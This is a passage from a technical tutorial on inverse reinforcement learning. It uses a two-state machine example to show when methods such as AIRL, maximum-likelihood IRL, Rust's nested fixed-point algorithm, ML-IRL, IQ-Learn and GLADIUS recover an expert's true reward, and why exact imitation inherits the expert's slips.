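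The expert's mistakes help reveal how much better Working is than Stopped. If the expert never slipped, any reward that made Working better would explain its behaviour, however small or large the difference. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the same problem arises if the expert takes the best action except for a fixed share of random choices. A soft-optimal expert's error rate does reveal the size of the difference, but the result depends on the assumed model of error. The same paper shows that its conditions for identifying a reward carry over to other smooth bonuses for randomness, though the recovered reward changes. For example, if the bonus were half the difference between one and the sum of the squared action probabilities, the same 10% slip rate would put Working 0.88 above Stopped instead of 2.34.

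### Why a shaped reward can fail when the dynamics change

In an example from Fu and colleagues, action $a$ leads from a starting state to state A, and action $b$ leads to state B. Returning from A earns 1 and returning from B loses 1. Shaping can move these amounts one step earlier, so that $a$ earns 1, $b$ loses 1 and the return journeys earn nothing. The best policy is still to choose $a$ every time. But if the destinations are swapped, so that $a$ leads to B, a learner with the shaped reward keeps choosing $a$ and loses 1 of true reward on every round trip.

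This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which holds for all transition probabilities, because their shaping term uses the state that actually follows. A shaped reward that takes only the current state and action as inputs has the next state under the old dynamics built into it, and it keeps using that state after the dynamics change.

The table compares three rewards that all produce a slip rate of 10% on the original machine. The last two columns show what a soft-optimal learner does with each reward after the rewiring from the previous section, in which "continue" leads to Stopped and "slip" keeps the machine in Working. The return is calculated with the true reward.

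| Learned reward | Continue | Slip | Stopped | Chooses "continue" after rewiring | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped is bad | 0 | 0 | −2.336 | 10% | 0.917 |
| Slips are bad | 0 | −2.102 | 0 | 89% | 0.557 |
| Expert's log-probabilities | −0.105 | −2.303 | 0 | 90% | 0.552 |

A fourth reward, which subtracts 2.102 for entering Stopped by any action, would also still work after the rewiring. It is a shaped version of the first reward, but its shaping term uses the actual next state. This reward is an exception to Fu and colleagues' claim that only a state-only reward can work under all dynamics. Their proof, which uses the example with A and B, covers only rewards that depend on the action.

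### When AIRL recovers the true reward

AIRL learns $f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ and keeps $g$ as the reward. Kang carefully sets out the conditions under which $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, as Fu and colleagues proved:

1. The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
2. Every action has a certain outcome.
3. The successor graph is connected and covers every state. This graph joins two states whenever some state can lead to either of them in one step. Fu and colleagues call the requirement decomposability.
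4. Training reaches an exact saddle point, at which the policy matches the expert and the discriminator is the best possible one.

At the saddle point, $f$ equals the soft advantage. With a state-only reward and certain outcomes, this means that

$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

for every possible step from $s$ to $s'$. Let $\Delta=h-V$ be the error in the potential. Rearranging gives

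$$\gamma\Delta(s')=\Delta(s)-\big(g(s)-r(s)\big).$$

The right side depends only on $s$, so $\Delta$ must have the same value at every state that $s$ can lead to. Any two states joined in the successor graph therefore have the same $\Delta$. If the graph is connected and covers every state, $\Delta$ is a constant $c$, and the equation gives $g=r+(1-\gamma)c$.

The machine meets the first three conditions. Its true reward depends only on the state, its actions have deterministic outcomes, and Working can lead to either state, which links the two states. At an exact saddle point, a state-only $g$ must therefore be 2.336 higher in Working than in Stopped. Both values of $g$ can still shift by the same constant, which is harmless. For example, adding 10 to $h$ in both states adds 1 to $g$ in both.

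AIRL's estimate differs from the true difference of 1 because AIRL assumes that the expert's temperature is 1. With this true difference, a soft-optimal expert slips 10% of the time at a temperature of 0.428, and AIRL recovers the true reward divided by that temperature. An observer who does not know the expert's temperature can therefore learn the reward only up to a constant and a scale.

### What breaks without each condition

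If $g$ may depend on the action, every choice of $h$ allows the same $f$. For example, with $h=1.054$ in Working and $0.948$ in Stopped, $g$ is zero for "continue" and for Stopped, and $-2.102$ for a slip, which is the second reward in the table. With this reward, as with the state-only one, the discriminator outputs $1/2$ on every transition.

A state-only $g$ removes the ambiguity, but a good fit does not show that the true reward depends only on the state. Suppose the true reward penalized each slip by 2.102, perhaps because slips damage a tool, and did not penalize time in Stopped. AIRL with a state-only $g$ would still match the expert perfectly, but it would wrongly assign the penalty to Stopped.

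Connectivity can fail in ordinary environments. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid coloured like a chessboard, where each move goes to a neighbouring square. Every move changes the square's colour, so the successor graph splits in two. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can add 1 to the reward of every white square and subtract 0.9 from every black one without changing the expert's behaviour, because the colours alternate along every path and the extra amounts cancel from one step to the next. A new learner that can also stay in place would earn the extra 1 repeatedly by waiting on a white square. If the expert had been able to stay in place during the demonstrations, the graph would have been connected and this problem would not have arisen.

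Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as simulated robots and Atari games satisfy it, so it is unclear how often the theorem covers the tasks on which people use AIRL. Also, if no action leads back to a starting state, the equations determine only $g-h$ there, so $g$ can take any value.

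Training is not guaranteed to meet the last condition, and stopping it early gives the wrong reward even where the theory applies. For example, the learner that slips 20% of the time had a gap of 3.03.

### Random outcomes and transition-aware rewards

Random outcomes cause two separate problems. First, AIRL's discriminator may be unable to represent the right answer. Suppose "continue" keeps the machine in Working 95% of the time and "slip" does so 20% of the time. Either action can then lead from Working to Working. If the expert still slips 10% of the time, $f$ should be $-0.105$ after "continue" and $-2.303$ after "slip". But with a state-only $g$, $f$ depends only on the two states, so it has the same value in both cases.

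The other problem would remain even if the discriminator could represent the answer. When outcomes are random, the proof shows only that the *average* of $\Delta$ over next states is the same for every action. This implies that $\Delta$ is constant only if the transition probabilities vary enough that no non-constant function has this property, a requirement that Kang calls completeness.

Fu and colleagues' general uniqueness theorem does not require deterministic transitions, and it fails in the following case. In each of three states, A, B and C, one action always leads to B, and the other leads to A or C with equal probability. Raising the reward of C by any amount and lowering that of A by the same amount does not change the expert's behaviour, because the expert can never choose C without an equal chance of A. Its choices therefore reveal only how the average reward of A and C compares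 with the reward of B. All three states are joined in the successor graph, so connectivity is not enough to make the reward unique. Gleave and Toyer's version of the theorem also requires deterministic transitions.

Completeness also helps explain why AIRL recovered the reward in Fu and colleagues' random problems, which the theorem does not cover. With 16 states and 4 actions, the equal-averages condition imposes 48 linear equations on the 16 values of $\Delta$. When the transition probabilities are drawn at random, almost certainly only a constant $\Delta$ satisfies them all.

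Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, address the first problem. They train a model $\hat T$ of the transitions alongside the reward and replace the potential of the sampled next state with its average under the model:

$$f(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\big[\phi(s')\mid s,a\big]-\phi(s).$$

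This $f$ no longer depends on which next state occurred, so it can equal the soft advantage if the model is accurate. The second problem remains. Kang notes that the change does not provide completeness, and because $R$ depends on the action, the whole shaping ambiguity persists even when outcomes are certain.

Zhan and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the model. For every reward that explains the expert under the true transitions, some reward explains it under the model and differs by at most $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}|S|\,\epsilon R_{\max}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $\epsilon$ is the model's error and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a 1% error and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 0.18 for a two-state problem. For a million states it is 90,000, which is far too large to be useful. The bound also doesn't imply that the algorithm finds the right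 reward among the many that fit.

The experiments show that the method imitates well, but their scores don't measure whether the learned reward was the true one. On simulated robot tasks with added random noise, each method was given 10 demonstrations. The new method scored 2,509 on Walker and 889 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,170 and 464 for AIRL, and took a tenth as many steps in the environment. It also trained on synthetic experience from the transition model, which contributed much of its efficiency in the paper's own tests.

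### A known reward for one action in each state

Economists usually settle the ambiguity differently, by assuming that the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action $a_s$, is already known. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacement, and its reward comes from the price of a new engine.

Kang gives Magnac and Thesmar's argument in three steps. The expert's log-probabilities supply the differences between the $Q$ values of the actions in each state. Applying the soft-optimal equations to the anchor action then gives an equation in which the state values are the only unknowns:

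$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big].$$

The equation has exactly one solution because the discount shrinks any error each time we apply the right side. Once we know $V$, the rearranged equation from the identification theorem gives the reward of every other action. Unlike AIRL's theorem, this argument allows random outcomes and action-dependent rewards, and it doesn't require a connected successor graph. It requires the transition probabilities or a way to estimate averages under them.

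On the machine, let "continue" be the anchor in Working and the only action be the anchor in Stopped. Suppose we know that their rewards, in units of the expert's temperature, are 2.336 and 0. The equation gives values of 24.41 for Working and 21.97 for Stopped. The reward for a slip is then

$$\log 0.1+24.41-0.9\times 21.97=2.336,$$

the same as for "continue". The method has correctly worked out that a slip costs nothing in itself and is bad only because it leads to Stopped.

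Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true for explaining behaviour on one machine, and people commonly set every anchor reward to zero. But predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires the true anchor rewards. With both anchors at zero, the same calculation gives $-2.102$ for a slip, which is the second reward in the table and fails after the rewiring. We cannot test the anchor rewards with demonstrations from a single environment, because some reward fits the expert whatever anchor rewards we choose.

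### Demonstrations from a second environment

Changing the transition probabilities or discount can expose a wrong reward, and it can also help identify the true one. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two soft-optimal experts with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities or discounts differ sufficiently. Each policy alone determines the reward except for one unknown value per state. Requiring a single reward to fit both policies gives one equation for each state-action pair, which is usually enough to find all the unknowns except the constant.

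The rewired machine is different enough that a handful of recorded choices would separate the two explanations. If the expert dislikes Stopped, it will choose "continue" there 10% of the time, and if it dislikes slipping, it will do so 89% of the time.

A different discount also satisfies the theorem on this machine but is much less useful. A second expert with a discount of 0.8 would slip 12.2% of the time if it disliked Stopped and 10.1% if it disliked slipping. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 900 recorded choices from Working. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

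A known end time can replace a second environment. Suppose the machine shuts down permanently after a fixed number of steps and the expert knows when. A slip on the expert's last choice has no future consequences, so an expert that dislikes only Stopped would slip half the time, while one that dislikes slipping itself would slip only 11% of the time. The second-to-last choice then shows how much the expert dislikes Stopped. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires a reward that stays the same over time, a known reward at the end, and enough demonstrations to estimate the policy separately at each step.

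### Why matching occupancies does not determine a reward

When the learner matches the expert perfectly, GAIL's discriminator outputs $1/2$ whatever the expert's reward was, so it contains no evidence about the reward. The learner's policy still does, because it equals the expert's policy, and someone who knew the anchor rewards could apply the three steps above to it.

Another idea is to fit a value function $Q$ to the matched behaviour and work backwards to a reward through the Bellman equation. This equation says that an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and it must hold for every state-action pair separately. Kang shows why matching does not enforce it. For any policy $\pi$ and any function $Q$, whether or not $Q$ is a correct value function,

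$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\Big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\mid s,a\big]\Big)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,a_0)\big],$$

because each term added at one step cancels at the next. The occupancy measure therefore constrains only a weighted average of the errors in the Bellman equation, and positive errors in some states can cancel negative ones in others.

For example, suppose $Q$ is 9.17 for all three of the machine's state-action pairs, so that slipping and continuing look equally good. Under the expert's policy and the true reward, without an entropy bonus, the Bellman error is $-0.083$ for both actions in Working and $0.917$ in Stopped. The expert spends 91.7% of its discounted time in Working and 8.3% in Stopped, so the weighted average error is zero even though the Bellman equation fails for every pair. Working backwards from this $Q$ gives the same reward, 0.917, in both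 states.

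## Learning rewards by maximum likelihood

Maximum-likelihood IRL chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. It needs no discriminator, and its reward does not vanish when the learner matches the expert. Economists have estimated preferences this way since the 1980s. The approach is closely related to occupancy matching, and for some reward classes the two are the same problem.

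### The objective

Let $r_\theta$ be a reward with parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write the problem on two levels:

$$\max_\theta\;L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

$$\text{where}\quad\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

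The upper level scores a reward by how well it predicts the expert's actions, and the lower level computes those predictions. The probability of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, but these do not depend on $\theta$, so they do not affect which $\theta$ maximizes the likelihood.

Behaviour cloning minimises the same loss but has no lower-level planning problem. It adjusts the policy directly, so an action recorded in one state affects the policy in another only if the network generalises between them. Maximum-likelihood IRL adjusts the reward and then plans, so the recorded action affects the policy in other states through the dynamics.

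Suppose the two-state machine can also start in a third state, Jammed, where one button leads to Working and another to Stopped. No demonstration includes Jammed, so a cloned policy has no data for it. But if the reward depends only on the state, the expert's 10% slip rate shows how much it prefers going to Working over Stopped. The same preference applies in Jammed, so maximum-likelihood IRL predicts that the expert would press the button for Working 90% of the time.

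### With an unrestricted reward, the optimum is the expert's policy

The prediction about Jammed came from requiring the reward to depend only on the state. A two-step proof shows that if the reward can be any function of state and action, maximizing the likelihood alone gives no more than cloning does.

First, any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. The lower level therefore excludes none of these policies, and searching over all rewards is the same as searching over all of them.

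Second, the expected log-likelihood in a state $s$ splits into two parts:

$$\sum_a\pi_E(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=-H(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s))-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The entropy of the expert's choices does not depend on $\theta$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so the likelihood is highest when $\pi_\theta=\pi_E$ in every state the expert visits. Kang proves the same result for policies written as a softmax of $Q$ values.

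In the machine example, a reward that predicts a 10% slip rate has an average log-likelihood of $-0.325$ per choice in Working, and one that predicts 20% has $-0.362$. The gap of 0.037 is the KL divergence between the two predictions. All shaped versions of the first reward also predict 10%, so they all achieve the same maximum likelihood.

### The likelihood as a difference of returns

A short calculation connects this objective to the adversarial ones. The log-probability of an action under $\pi_\theta$ is its soft advantage, $r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s')]-V_\theta(s)$. When we add these up along the expert's trajectories with their discounts, the values cancel from one step to the next, leaving

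$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The first term is the expert's return under the learned reward, and the second is the highest return any policy can achieve under that reward, including the entropy bonus.

With a penalty of 2.34 for each step in Stopped, the expert's discounted return is $-1.93$ and the value of Working is 1.05, so the log-likelihood is $-1.93 - 1.05 = -2.98$. The expert makes 9.17 discounted choices in Working with an average log-probability of $-0.325$, and multiplying these gives the same answer.

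Differentiating the formula gives the gradient that Zeng and colleagues use. It is the discounted sum of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ along the expert's trajectories minus the same sum along trajectories of $\pi_\theta$. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the maximum-entropy IRL gradient.

### Rust's nested method

Economists call these models dynamic discrete choice models. They replace the entropy bonus with factors that affect the choice but that the observer cannot see. Kang shows that if these factors follow the Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the equations for $Q$ and for the choice probabilities are the same as those for an entropy bonus at temperature 1. No amount of data on states and actions could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

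John Rust's method for fitting such a model, from his 1987 study of bus engines, is called the nested fixed-point algorithm:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data, or assume that they are known.
2. Choose starting values for the reward parameters $\theta$.
3. In the inner loop, solve the soft-optimal equations for $Q_\theta$ and compute the choice probabilities.
4. In the outer loop, compute the likelihood of the recorded choices and move $\theta$ uphill.
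5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, proved that this is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL when the reward is linear in known features. Both use the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, and their gradients are equal. The methods originated independently.

As usual with maximum likelihood, the method's estimates are as precise as possible in large samples if the model is right. Its weakness is the amount of computation in the inner loop. Rust normally solves this loop with Newton's method, which needs few steps, but Rawat and Rust estimate that each step takes about $|S|^3$ operations. That is a billion operations for a thousand states and $10^{18}$ for a million.

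Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way round the inner loop in 1993. The data already show roughly how the expert behaves, so one can estimate the expert's policy first and use it to compute the future consequences of each action. On the machine, under a policy that slips 10% of the time, a slip leads to 0.826 more discounted steps in Stopped than continuing does. It also loses 0.268 of future entropy bonus. For the log-odds against slipping to equal $\log 9=2.197$, the penalty $c$ for a step in Stopped must satisfy

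$$0.268+0.826\,c=2.197,$$

which gives $c=2.336$ without solving the soft-optimal equations for any trial reward.

This shortcut passes errors in the estimated policy on to the reward. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced these errors by repeating the calculation, each time using the policy implied by the latest reward. Sanghvi and colleagues note that this usually takes fewer than ten rounds and reaches Rust's answer if the first estimate is close enough. All these methods need the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions.

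### ML-IRL: one policy step, then one reward step

ML-IRL, the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, removes the inner loop in a different way, by not finishing it. Each round has four steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy $\pi_k$ under the current reward, giving its soft $Q$ values.
2. Improve the policy once, by setting $\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)$ proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$.
3. Sample one expert trajectory and one trajectory of the new policy.
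4. Move $\theta$ by a step size times the difference between the two trajectories' discounted sums of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$.

The table shows this loop applied to the machine, using exact frequencies instead of sampled trajectories. The only parameter is the penalty for a step in Stopped. The penalty starts at zero, the first policy chooses actions at random, and the step size is 1.

| Round | Learner's slip rate | Penalty after the round |
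|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% | 1.79 |
| 2 | 16.3% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 10.8% | 2.31 |
| 4 | 10.2% | 2.32 |

In the first round the learner spends 2.62 discounted steps in Stopped and the expert 0.83, so the penalty rises by the difference, 1.79. The updates shrink as the two figures converge, and the penalty settles at 2.34. In the same example, AIRL's slip rate swung from one side of 10% to the other because its $f$ had to account for the learner's state frequencies, which ML-IRL's reward does not have to do.

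If the inner loop stops early, step 3 samples from the wrong policy. The gradient formula requires the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, and $\pi_{k+1}$ has only moved closer to it. Zeng and colleagues address this by changing the reward slowly. A policy step shrinks the error in the $Q$ values by at least the factor $\gamma$, while a reward step adds an error proportional to the change in $\theta$. If the reward steps are small enough, the policy stays close to the soft-optimal policy as the reward changes.

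Their theorem shows that over $K$ rounds, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the average squared length of the likelihood's gradient is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt K$. The average gap between the log-probabilities of $\pi_{k+1}$ and those of the soft-optimal policy shrinks at the same rate, so halving either bound takes four times as many rounds. The theorem assumes that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters and that every policy quickly settles into a steady pattern of state visits. It also assumes exact $Q$ values, whereas the practical version runs a few steps of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

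A small gradient shows only that training has reached a stationary point. When the reward is linear in known features, the likelihood is concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum. With a neural network, the point could be a poor local solution. Convergence to a stationary point is still more than anyone has proved for AIRL, whose discriminator gradient need not follow the likelihood gradient. Neither guarantee means that ML-IRL recovers the true reward, because differently shaped rewards can have equal likelihood and ML-IRL may stop at any of them. When Zeng and colleagues want the reward to transfer, they make it depend only on the state, as Fu and colleagues did. The reward step then needs only the demonstrated states, so it also works when the expert's actions weren't recorded.

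### Offline ML-IRL: planning in a learned world model

ML-IRL has to run the learner in the environment, which is unacceptable for clinical decisions or cars on public roads. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), Zeng, Li and colleagues replaced the environment with a world model, a learned estimate $\hat T$ of the transition probabilities. They fit it to recorded transitions, some of which may come from people other than the expert.

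A learned model is unreliable where it has little data, and a planner is likely to exploit its errors. The lower level of offline ML-IRL therefore adds a penalty $U(s,a)$ whose magnitude grows with the model's uncertainty. In practice, the penalty is computed from statistics of an ensemble of separately trained models, such as how much their predictions vary. The learner then plans in $\hat T$ with the reward $r_\theta+U$, and the rest of the loop is unchanged.

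The expert's trajectories come from the real environment and the learner's from the model, so the values no longer cancel exactly when we add up the log-probabilities. Zeng and colleagues drop the leftover term and maximise a surrogate,

$$\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big],$$

where $V_\theta$ is the value in the world model. They prove that $\hat L$ differs from the true likelihood by at most a constant times the model's average error on the state-action pairs that the expert visits. Errors elsewhere do not enter the bound, so the data need to cover only the expert's part of the environment.

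For small discrete problems, they also bound the number of transitions needed to bring the likelihood of the chosen reward within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. This bound grows with the number of state-action pairs the expert visits times the number of states the expert visits, divided by $\epsilon^2$. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bound more than a hundredfold.

In the machine example, an error in the world model can distort the learned reward. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a stopped machine restarts only half the time, and $U$ is zero because the ensemble agrees on the mistake. Maximising $\hat L$ matches the learner's time in Stopped under the model to the expert's time in Stopped on the real machine. Since each stop lasts longer in the model, the learner has to slip only 5.5% of the time, which takes a penalty of 1.68 instead of 2.34. A learner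 trained with that penalty on the real machine would slip 16% of the time. Maximising the true likelihood in the same faulty model would reproduce the 10% slip rate but give a penalty of 1.24, so a perfect fit to the expert's choices would not reveal the error either.

Kang sees offline ML-IRL as essentially Hotz and Miller's approach with neural networks and a caution penalty, and argues that it still has the old difficulty of estimating transitions in many dimensions. That is a fair description of what can go wrong, but the coverage result still matters in practice because experts tend to visit a small part of a large state space.

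### IQ-Learn, the borderline case

IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the same saddle-point problem as occupancy matching. It then replaces the reward with a $Q$ function. Through the soft-optimal equations, any $Q$ defines a state value $V_Q$, a policy $\pi_Q$ and a reward

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_Q(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

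for which $\pi_Q$ is soft-optimal. The search over policies disappears, because the best policy for $r_Q$ is already known. What remains is one maximisation over $Q$:

$$\max_Q\;\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,r_Q(s,a)-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_Q(s_0)\big]-\lambda\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,\frac{r_Q(s,a)^2}{4}.$$

The first two terms are the expert's return minus the best possible return, the same difference that gave the likelihood earlier. They equal $\sum\rho_E(s,a)\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$ by the same cancellation, as Kang points out. The main part of an objective derived from occupancy matching is thus the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which behaviour cloning also maximises.

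Adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves $\pi_Q$ unchanged, and so leaves the sum of those two terms unchanged. The choice between shaped rewards therefore depends only on the last term, which penalises large rewards.

With a very small $\lambda$, the learned reward on the machine is 0.19 for "continue" and $-0.91$ for both a slip and a step in Stopped. The two penalties are equal because of how often the expert visits each state-action pair, and they give no evidence about what the expert dislikes. After the rewiring in which "continue" leads to Stopped, a learner with this reward would choose "continue" 58% of the time and have a normalised return of 0.657. That is better than the 0.557 from a reward that penalises only slips, but well short of the 0.917 from one that penalises only Stopped.

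Zeng and colleagues criticise IQ-Learn because its $Q$ function depends on the dynamics and does not strictly satisfy the soft-optimal equations. The second criticism can apply only to the approximations used in practice, since $r_Q$ satisfies the equations by definition when the average over next states is exact. The more basic problem is that the data do not determine a unique reward, so the choice depends on a preference for small rewards.

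### Adding a Bellman equation at an anchor action

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, also fit a $Q$ function, but settle the question with the known reward of an anchor action $a_s$ in each state. Their objective, called an expected risk, adds a second loss to the cloning loss:

$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf{1}\{a=a_s\}\big(r(s,a_s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')\mid s,a_s]-Q(s,a_s)\big)^2\Big].$$

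The indicator $\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}$ is 1 when the expert took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. Neither loss involves an unknown reward. The first determines how the $Q$ values differ within each state, and the second determines their overall level. Together they contain the same information as Magnac and Thesmar's identification argument, but as one function to minimise.

The machine example shows how the two losses differ when the anchors are "continue" and the only action in Stopped, and their true rewards are known. Raising both $Q$ values in Working by 1 changes neither the predicted slip rate nor the first loss. However, the Bellman equation is now off by 0.1 in Working and 0.9 in Stopped, which adds 0.075 to the second loss. The first loss is enough for imitation alone, and Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering a reward.

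The average over next states inside the square is hard to estimate because the data contain only one next state for each recorded action. Using that state's value in place of the average adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V_Q(s')$ to the average squared error. If "continue" leads to Stopped 5% of the time, and the value of Stopped is 2.44 lower than that of Working, even the correct $Q$ would have an average squared error of 0.23 after "continue". An optimiser could lower this error by making the two values more alike, which would distort the reward, and more data would not prevent this.

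The remedy is a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, that predicts the average of $V_Q(s')$. Its own squared error estimates the variance, so it can be subtracted. The resulting algorithm, GLADIUS, repeats two steps:

1. Train $\zeta$ by ordinary regression to predict $V_Q(s')$ from the recorded state and action.
2. Take a gradient step on $Q$, using the cloning loss plus, at anchor actions, the squared one-sample error minus $\gamma^2\big(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a)\big)^2$.

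GLADIUS finally computes the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$. For each state-action pair, it estimates the average $\zeta(s,a)$ rather than the transition probabilities, and a single average is much easier to learn than a whole distribution over next states.

Kang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the correct $Q$ even though its objective is not convex. The proof relies on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared norm of the gradient is at least a constant multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum, so training cannot get stuck at a stationary point with a higher loss. With $N$ recorded transitions and $T$ gradient steps, the error falls as $N^{-1/2} + T^{-1/4}$.

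This guarantee is stronger than ML-IRL's for nonlinear models, but its conditions are demanding. The networks must be able to represent the right answer, and small changes in their parameters must be able to move their outputs on the data in every direction. Kang verifies the second condition for linear models with sufficiently varied features and for very wide networks whose weights stay close to where they started. Networks of ordinary size may not meet it. The anchor rewards must also be correct, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous".

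### Where the likelihood and adversarial objectives coincide

The likelihood, written as a difference of returns, is, up to the factor $1-\gamma$, the objective that Ho and Ermon's IRL step maximises without a regulariser. Unregularised IRL in their sense and maximum likelihood therefore choose the same reward from any given class.

If the class of rewards is convex, adversarial training on the plain difference in returns, with the same entropy bonus, reaches the same solution. This follows from the minimax argument behind Ho and Ermon's theorem. The rewards that a neural network can represent need not form a convex set, so the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks in general. For rewards linear in known features, Zeng and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood and maximum-entropy feature matching are dual problems. At the optimum, the log-likelihood is minus the highest entropy that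 any policy can have while matching the expert's feature counts. In the machine example, the log-likelihood is $-2.98$ and the entropy is 2.98.

With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward or the policy, maximum likelihood, AIRL at its saddle point, and GAIL without an entropy bonus all reach the expert's policy. They reach different policies when any of these conditions fails.

**Penalties on the reward.** By Ho and Ermon's theorem, GAIL with an entropy bonus of weight 1 maximises the likelihood minus GAIL's penalty on the reward. That penalty is strong enough that, on the machine, the learner slips 24% of the time, compared with 10% for plain maximum likelihood. GAIL users avoid this by giving the entropy bonus a very small weight or none.

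**Direction of the divergence.** When no available policy fits the expert, maximum likelihood is mode-covering, while AIRL's reward formula with an unrestricted discriminator is mode-seeking. For example, suppose an expert runs two machines equally often, slipping 0.1% of the time on one and 50% on the other, and the learner's model cannot distinguish between the machines. Maximum likelihood gives the mean slip rate of 25%. If each choice is considered on its own, minimising the reverse KL divergence averages the log-odds instead, which gives a slip rate of 3%, close to the expert's rate on the first machine.

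The difference comes from the classifier's loss, not from adversarial training as such. If adversarial training instead used the plain difference in returns, with an entropy bonus and a reward class that cannot distinguish the machines, the learner would match the total number of slips and also arrive at 25%.

**Finite data.** Rust's method computes the probability of each recorded choice. Occupancy matching and ML-IRL compare visits instead, and ML-IRL's gradient equals that of the likelihood only on average. In a recording with 20 choices in Working, two of them slips and the second on the final step, Rust's method counts both slips and estimates a slip rate of 10%. A method that compares time in Stopped counts only one step there and, ignoring discounting, estimates about 5%. Random outcomes can have a similar effect. If the machine broke down unusually often during the recording, comparing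 visits would make the expert seem more tolerant of Stopped, but the probabilities of the expert's choices would not change.

If a recording contains no slips, maximum likelihood has the same problem as exact occupancy matching. Each increase in the penalty for Stopped raises the likelihood slightly, so no reward maximizes it unless we bound the reward or penalize its size.

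## Whether these methods copy the expert's mistakes

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly also copies the expert's mistakes. On the two-state machine, the matched learner slips 10% of the time because the expert does. Learning a reward can sometimes remove the mistakes, because a planner can then optimise that reward without the expert's randomness. This works only when the mistakes fit the assumed model of how the expert errs.

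Demonstrations can contain three kinds of mistake. Some are random slips in behaviour that is mostly right, as when an operator who wants the machine to keep running presses the wrong button one time in ten. Others are systematic and push behaviour in one direction. For example, an operator who wrongly believes that the machine needs frequent rests might press the wrong button 60% of the time. The log can also be wrong even when the operator does well, for example because a fault swaps 5% of the recorded actions.

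### Why an exact match inherits the noise

The argument takes three steps:

1. At an exact match, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's.
2. The expected return is a weighted sum of the occupancy measure, whatever the reward.
3. The learner therefore earns exactly what the expert earns under every reward, including the true one.

The matched learner on the machine has a normalised return of 0.917, compared with 1 for an operator who never slips. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) prove that if several demonstrators supply equally many trajectories and standard IRL treats them as one expert, the resulting policy's return is the average of the demonstrators' returns. If one operator slips 10% of the time and another 60%, the learner slips 31% of the time and has a return of 0.783, halfway between theirs.

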